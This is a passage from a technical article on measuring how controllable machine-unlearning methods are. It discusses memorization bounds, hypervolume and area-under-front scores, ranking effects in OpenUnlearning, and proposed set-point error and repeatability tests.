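| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |

Deletion improves both measures but loses data. The two goals conflict only if the developer wants a greater distance from $p_1$. A distance of 4.5, for example, would require a mean of 3, which lies 0.5 from $p_2$, and random deletion can't be expected to produce that mean.

Allouah and colleagues reduce the number of deletions needed by first deleting the unwanted examples that least resemble $p_2$. To halve a classifier's accuracy on cats in CIFAR-10, they had to delete 50% of the cat images this way, compared with 80% at random. Accuracy on the other classes stayed at about 82%. For profane comments, the method reduced deletions by 15%. Recall, the share of those comments that a toxicity classifier catches, barely changed until they had deleted about 80% of them. The number of deletions is thus a poor guide to how much a model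 forgets.

The theory also covers models trained on the edited data. Their extra loss on the unwanted population is at least $a-\delta_1$, where $\delta_1$ is the part of the divergence that comes from the inputs alone. If the two populations differ only in their inputs and follow the same labeling rule, $\delta_1$ is at least as large as $a$ and the bound gives no guarantee. The method also requires retraining, so it does not help a developer who lacks the resources for it.

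### PINT's bound on memorization

For language models, the closest thing to a guarantee is a bound that Shkabrii and colleagues published with PINT in November 2026. It concerns exact memorization, the share of forget-set tokens that the model predicts correctly. Because this share includes lucky guesses at common words, they subtract a baseline, which is how often the model's predictions would match tokens drawn at random from the forget set. The baseline is about 1% on TOFU.

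PINT minimizes $\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}+\mathcal{L}_r$, where HSIC measures how strongly the final-layer activations depend on the tokens that should follow. The developer sets the forgetting strength $\lambda$. For any model $\theta$,

$$\text{exact memorization}-\text{baseline}\ \le\ C_\theta\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}} .$$

The factor $C_\theta$ is small when similar activations lead to the same predicted token. If $C_\theta=2$, reducing HSIC from 0.04 to 0.01 lowers the bound from 0.4 to 0.2. If $C_\theta$ doubles to 4 during that reduction, the bound stays at 0.4.

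In experiments with models of up to seven billion parameters, raising $\lambda$ alone lowered both exact memorization and the bound, and $C_\theta$ never grew enough to offset the fall in HSIC. But $C_\theta$ depends on the finished model, so a developer can't calculate the bound from $\lambda$ before the run. Shkabrii and colleagues leave to future work guarantees that hold before unlearning. After the run, the developer can measure exact memorization directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining why PINT works than for certifying a particular model.

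The bound doesn't cover the quality of the model's answers either. On TOFU, a weak setting often left in place the facts meant to be forgotten. A moderate one replaced many of them with plausible made-up ones but garbled some answers, and a strong one mostly produced empty answers. Exact memorization concerns only the original text, so even with a low bound, the model could still reveal the same fact when someone rewords the question.

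## How to test whether control is predictable

Unless a theorem covers the finished model, a developer needs experiments to learn how well a setting predicts the outcome. Researchers often run an unlearning method at many settings, but they usually score the resulting models as a set. This score measures how good the available balances between forgetting and utility are, but does not reflect which setting produced which balance.

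### Hypervolume

Hwang and Lim borrowed hypervolume from research on multi-objective optimization. If fidelity and efficacy both run from 0 to 1, each model dominates the rectangle between a reference point, here (0, 0), and its own scores. The hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once.

Suppose a method produces three models with fidelity and efficacy of (0.95, 0.60), (0.90, 0.80) and (0.80, 0.95). The best efficacy available is 0.95 up to a fidelity of 0.80, then 0.80 up to a fidelity of 0.90, and 0.60 up to a fidelity of 0.95. The hypervolume is

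$$0.80\times0.95+0.10\times0.80+0.05\times0.60=0.87 .$$

A single model at (0.95, 0.95) scores 0.9025, so a method with one fixed balance can outscore a method that offers three. For example, retraining has nothing to adjust, but it scored 94.88 on CIFAR-10, while CUP scored 91.83.

The hypervolume of one model is the product of its scores, so we can estimate how much CUP's range of settings contributed. The CUP models closest to retraining averaged 97.79, 98.44, 91.73 and 98.94 on the four measures, which multiply as fractions to about 87.4%. One model with these scores therefore accounts for roughly 95% of CUP's hypervolume and slightly exceeds the weighted sum's 87.04, which took 20 settings.

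Hwang and Lim argue that hypervolume measures something that closeness to the retrained model does not. Gradient ascent came closer to the retrained model than random labeling, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, but its hypervolume was lower, at 79.90 compared with 82.63. They conclude that one good model does not guarantee a useful method. But random labeling also scores higher when only each method's closest model is counted, with a product of about 77.0 compared with 75.9 for gradient ascent. The two measures therefore disagree here even without any difference in the range of balances.

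Hypervolume also can't detect scrambled settings, so Methods P and Q from the earlier invented example would score the same.

The score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the method:

- **Reference point.** With the reference at (0, 0), the three models above beat a single model at (0.90, 0.90) by 0.87 to 0.81. If a developer considers anything below 0.70 useless and moves the reference to (0.70, 0.70), the single model wins by 0.040 to 0.035.
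- **Scaling.** For generated images, Hwang and Lim convert the FID, where lower is better, to $100-100\,\mathrm{FID}/M$, with a minimum of zero. FIDs of 10 and 20 become 90 and 80 if $M=100$, but 60 and 20 if $M=25$.
- **Number of settings.** Another model can raise the hypervolume but never lower it. Without the middle model, the three-model example scores 0.85 instead of 0.87. Hwang and Lim allotted every method 20 settings for this reason of fairness, or at least with that effect, though the grid they list for one method has only 12 combinations.

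Hypervolume counts only the best outcomes, so an erratic method can also score well. A lucky run enlarges the area no matter how poor the other runs are.

### The area under the front

Shkabrii and colleagues use a two-dimensional version of the same idea to compare PINT with six other methods. They rescale forgetting so that the original model scores 0 and the target scores 1. They express utility as a fraction of the original model's, after subtracting the score expected from guessing on multiple-choice tests. They cap both scores at 1. The area under the front is 1 if a method reaches the target without losing utility, and 0 if it forgets nothing.

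The results of their 70-billion-parameter model on the cybersecurity questions and the general exam, where guessing would score 25% on both, show how the calculation works:

$$\text{forgetting}=\frac{53.0-27.6}{53.0-25}=0.91,\qquad \text{utility}=\frac{75.0-25}{75.2-25}=0.996 .$$

This one model would have an area of about 0.90 by itself. So, as with hypervolume, a method can score high without offering a choice of balances between forgetting and utility.

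The caps remove some quirks of hypervolume, since a model gets no extra credit for forgetting more than the target. It also gets no penalty, so the area is the same whether a model stops at the retrained model's level or goes far past it with the same utility.

PINT's area averaged 0.95 over the benchmarks, and no other method's average exceeded 0.90. One chart in the paper rescales the areas so that the best method on each benchmark scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Areas of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 would become 1, 0.5 and 0, so the chart shows the order of the methods but not how large the differences are.

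The search that produced these areas covered 2,400 settings and took 2,000 GPU-hours, an average of 43 settings and 36 GPU-hours per front. It used one random seed within each benchmark, so running every setting with three seeds would have taken about 6,000 GPU-hours.

Shkabrii and colleagues extended each range of settings until it ran from almost no change to the target level of forgetting, and they added values wherever a small change in a setting caused a sharp change in the result. The location and size of those jumps are information about control that a developer would want, but the fronts don't show them because the added points fill the gaps.

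### How selection changes the ranking

Most comparisons choose one model per method instead of plotting a trade-off front. *OpenUnlearning* gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU and selected models by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, which is low if either score is low. It left privacy out of the selection because its privacy score requires a retrained model. It then ranked the selected models with and without that score.

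| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Rank with privacy | Rank without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1 | 6 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 8 | 1 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | – | – |

Gradient difference moved from last place to first even though its model stayed the same. *OpenUnlearning* reports that the rule for choosing a model during tuning can also change the ranking significantly, because a different rule may pick a different one of the 27 models.

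The harmonic mean of the retrained model's forgetting and utility scores is 0.47, and six of the eight methods scored higher. The selection rule therefore favored models that forget more than retraining would. SimNPO came within 0.01 of the retrained model's forgetting score, but this isn't evidence of control, because nobody had requested that level.

### A test for each part of controllability

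Testing control requires keeping each setting paired with its result. The six parts of controllability lead to six tests:

| Part | What to measure | Sign of good control |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | share of the useful range that the settings reach | close to 100% |
| Monotonic response | rank correlation between setting and forgetting | close to 1 |
| Fine resolution | largest jump between neighboring settings | small compared with the range |
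| Low set-point error | average gap between requested and obtained levels | within the developer's tolerance |
| Repeatability | spread over random seeds at one setting | smaller than the steps between settings |
| Transfer | set-point error on new forget sets and models | similar to the error during calibration |

Coverage depends on what counts as useful. On Llama-2-7B, RMU's settings gave extraction strengths of 0.41 to 0.51, which cover only an eighth of the range from the original 0.80 down to zero.

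Rank correlation compares the order of the settings with the order of the results. If the $n$ results have no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of setting $i$, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

The score is 1 if a higher control setting always produces a larger effect, and around 0 if the order is random. Method P scores 1, Method Q scores −0.1, and RMU, whose results are uneven, scores 0.62.

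A method can have a high rank correlation between a setting and forgetting even if forgetting jumps sharply between two neighboring values. For the selective method in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, the rank correlation between learning rate and forgetting is 0.98, but the last of the four steps accounts for two-thirds of the total change in forgetting. The size of a jump also depends on the spacing between the tested values, so testers should add more values around the largest jump. If the jump stays about as large when the spacing shrinks, the method has no usable setting in between.

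Repeating runs with different seeds shows which changes between settings are real. In the same study, results from three seeds at one learning rate had a standard deviation of 2.3 solved problems, so two single runs should differ by six or seven problems before anyone treats the difference as real. Three runs give only a rough estimate of that threshold, and the spread was smaller with an NPO loss, at 41, 39 and 39 solved problems. When the study varied the number of attention matrices updated, solved problems fell from 44 with 32 matrices to 39 with 88 and 37 with 96, then rose to 39 with 104, though that rise could easily be chance.

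Repeatability has to be tested on several forget sets because it can vary between them. When Hwang and Lim removed single classes from the house-number dataset, CUP's membership inference score for class 0 averaged 99.99 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.01. For class 3, it averaged 70.87 with a standard deviation of 35.28, compared with a standard deviation of 0.59 for the weighted sum. CUP made the model misclassify 84% of class 3, compared with 61% for the weighted sum, but its privacy result for that class was close to unpredictable.

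### A worked example of set-point error

Set-point error can be calculated only if the request and the result are in the same unit. Suppose a developer requests utility losses of 1, 2 and 4 percentage points from each of two hypothetical methods.

| Requested loss | Method A: loss | Method A: forgetting (%) | Method B: loss | Method B: forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 50 | 0.3 | 55 |
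| 2 | 2.1 | 65 | 5.0 | 85 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 80 | 5.2 | 90 |

Method A misses by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 points, for a mean error of 0.17. Method B misses by 0.7, 3.0 and 1.2, for a mean of 1.63. A method that always lost 2 points, whatever was requested, would have a mean error of 1.0, so B does worse than no control. Every test of this kind should include such a baseline.

The other scores don't show the problem. Both methods have a rank correlation of 1 between request and loss. If utility starts at 100%, B has a higher hypervolume than A, 0.88 compared with 0.79. A developer with time for many runs might reasonably prefer B, while one who has a single run and can't lose more than 2 points needs A.

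The average also treats overshoot and undershoot alike. If the request is a limit, a loss of 0.3 points instead of 1 is harmless, but a loss of 5 instead of 2 breaks the limit. The tester should therefore also report the worst overshoot, which is 0.2 points for A and 3.0 for B.

Some errors are easy to correct. A third method that always produced twice the requested loss would have a mean error of 2.33, the worst of the three, but the developer could correct this by halving every request. Relabeling B's settings wouldn't help a developer who wants a loss of 1 or 2 points, because none of these settings produces a loss between 0.3 and 5.0.

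This suggests a fair way to test methods whose settings have no natural unit, such as a loss weight. The tester first runs several settings on a few forget sets and draws a curve from setting to result. For each new request, the tester reads the setting off the curve, runs the method once and records the error. The curve has to stay fixed across the new requests, because adjusting it after seeing their results would turn the test back into tuning.

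Afterward the tester can keep adjusting the setting and count the training runs until the result is close enough. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, Method A needs one run for each request in the table, and Method B misses all three on the first try. The count should include the runs used for calibration. If a calibration curve takes 15 runs and each request then takes one, the average over 30 requests is 1.5 runs per request. If searching from scratch takes six runs per request, calibrating takes fewer runs in total from the fourth request onward.

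Testing small requests also requires many questions. On 2,000 questions that a model answers with 75% accuracy, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a tester couldn't tell A's errors from zero. Comparing answers to the same questions before and after unlearning reduces this noise.

### New forget sets and held-out data

Calibration is most likely to fail when the forget set changes. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026), which tested models that take images and text, raising the share of data to be forgotten from 5% to 20% increased both forgetting and damage to utility for all the methods compared. Gradient difference preserved utility best even at 20%. A setting chosen from a curve drawn at 5% could therefore cause too much forgetting at 20%, so a test should cover several sizes of forget set as well as several subjects.

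When retraining is practical, the tester can retrain the model for each new forget set and use the result as the target. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), which removes people with noisy data from models that recognize engagement, checks how closely unlearning matches retraining at several forget-set sizes. It also plots accuracy against measured forgetting. Between the sizes it labels $K=3$ and $K=5$, forgetting kept increasing while the gain in accuracy leveled off, so a tester could not have predicted the effect on accuracy from a setting calibrated for forgetting.

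Using a retrained model to score a test is legitimate, even though a developer wouldn't have one, as long as it isn't used to choose the setting. *OpenUnlearning* likewise keeps its privacy scores out of tuning. It also argues that developers may tune directly on the forget set, because they know what they want to erase. That is reasonable for a fixed piece of text, but tuning on the forget set doesn't show that a model has forgotten a fact or a face.

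Chew and colleagues split each subject's images into five for training and ten for testing, on both the forget and retain sides. They choose settings by training scores alone, so the test images can't influence the choice. But because training scores overstate forgetting and retention, this rule may favor settings that overfit. A third group of images, used only for choosing settings, would avoid this problem and still keep the test images out of the choice.

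The data that define the target can introduce errors too. *H2DF* (2026) calibrates a target band for the loss on each forgotten example by using losses on text that the model never trained on. With $n$ calibration examples, the estimated share of losses below any given value is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true share. At $\delta=0.05$, that is about 10 percentage points for 200 examples and 3 for 2,000. The bound covers only chance in the sample. As *H2DF* points out, a large calibration set that doesn't match the forgotten text can still define the wrong target.

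### More than one measure of forgetting

A method can hit its target on one measure and miss it on another, so the tester should calculate set-point error separately for each measure. For example, RMU's results on pictures and on names differed by more than 80 points.

The measures should have different weaknesses. *OpenUnlearning* scores measures on how well they separate models with and without the target knowledge, where 0.5 is chance, and on how well they hold up when unlearned models are briefly trained on the forget set again. Extraction strength scored 0.92 for separation and 0.68 for holding up, while the probability of a paraphrased answer scored 0.71 and 0.98. A result that looks right on both measures is more convincing than one that looks right on only one.

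At least one measure should examine the model's internal representations. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that several methods reduced accuracy on the forget set to nearly zero and lowered the success of membership inference attacks, while the models' internal representations stayed far from those of retrained models. It compared representations with CKA, a similarity score that is 1 for representations that are identical up to rotation and scale. Models retrained with different random choices averaged 0.800 with each other on the forget set, and the unlearned models scored substantially lower. The right target for this measure is therefore around 0.8, since even retrained models don't reach 1.0 with each other.

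### A test to borrow from language models

Researchers who study steerability, meaning how reliably a language model produces what users ask for, already measure the gap between request and result. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rewrite texts with changes in reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They scored each attribute from 0 to 1 and defined steering error as the straight-line distance between the point given by the requested scores and the point given by the rewrite's actual scores.

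They split this error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Side effects are the movement at right angles to that direction, divided by the size of the actual change.

The same calculation works for unlearning. Suppose a developer asks for forgetting to rise by 0.4 with no change in related knowledge, but forgetting rises by only 0.3 and related knowledge falls by 0.3. The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.3^2}=0.32$. Miscalibration is $0.1/0.4=0.25$, and the side-effect score is $0.3/\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}=0.71$. A higher setting might fix the shortfall in forgetting, but it would probably make the side effect worse.

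Chang and colleagues tested 64 texts with 32 requests each and chose the texts and requests to cover the scales evenly. Requests in real chats cluster around common combinations such as "more formal and longer", so a test based on them can miss failures on less common requests. Unlearning tests can similarly miss failures at other settings if they cover only a method's recommended one.

The largest model in their main comparison, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random results. In the Llama 3.1 family, increasing the model size from 8 to 70 billion parameters reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455. Side effects remained high, and the lowest median was 0.718. Generating many answers and keeping the one closest to the request worked well but took a lot of computation. This comparison distinguishes what a model can produce from what it produces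 on request, much as counting training runs does for unlearning.

Testers would have to use far fewer requests for unlearning, because each one takes a training run, whereas a rewriting request takes one prompt. PINT's search averaged 50 minutes per setting, and at that rate 2,048 requests would take about 1,700 GPU-hours.

Chang and colleagues also assume that every request is achievable. In unlearning, complete forgetting with no loss of utility may be impossible, so a method with good control could still fail a test that required both. The tester can avoid this by specifying only a level of forgetting or only a limit on utility loss. Alternatively, the tester can request only combinations that some method has already reached.

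### Which tests researchers have run

Published experiments cover parts of this protocol:

| Test | Closest published results |
|---|---|
| Range covered | Feng and colleagues search for the strongest and mildest useful settings |
| Order of settings | Hwang and Lim plot four measures against $\gamma$; Shkabrii and colleagues plot exact memorization against $\lambda$ |
| Largest jump | Shkabrii and colleagues add settings where results change sharply |
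| Set-point error | Wang and colleagues request 90% retention and get 86% to 94%; *How Hard Can It Be?* compares the rise in forget-set loss with the demand $Q$ |
| Spread over seeds | Hwang and Lim use five seeds for image classifiers; *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* uses three at one learning rate |
| New forget sets and models | Yüce and colleagues reuse settings on smaller forget sets; Bu and colleagues reuse loss weights on five models |
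| Runs needed | *How Hard Can It Be?* counts the epochs needed to reach a target loss |

Wang and colleagues come closest to a set-point test, because they state a target level of retention and measure the level they achieve. But they search for the mixing share separately for each model, so their result shows how well the search works, not whether a share chosen beforehand would transfer to another model.

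HAMU's response was predictable in one setup, where the rise in loss closely tracked $Q$. *How Hard Can It Be?* also tested five levels of overlap between the forget and retain sets, and the version that constrains forgetting raised the forget-set loss at every level. These results confirm the direction of the change on new forget sets, but they don't measure how far its size differs from the prediction.

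The same paper set a forget-set loss of 1.0 as the goal and counted the epochs each method took to reach it. A higher $Q$ reached the goal in fewer epochs but left the model worse on the retain set. The plot leaves out methods that never reached the goal, but a test of control should count them as failures. An epoch also takes less compute than a complete run with new settings, so the number of epochs doesn't measure how much searching a developer would have to do.

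None of these experiments calibrates a setting on some forget sets, requests several levels on others, and reports the gap between the requested and achieved levels. Such a test is feasible for a small model. Calibrating with five settings on four forget sets and three seeds would take 60 runs, and testing three requested levels on six new forget sets with three seeds would take another 54. At 50 minutes each, the 114 runs would take 95 GPU-hours, less than three times the average GPU time for one of PINT's fronts.
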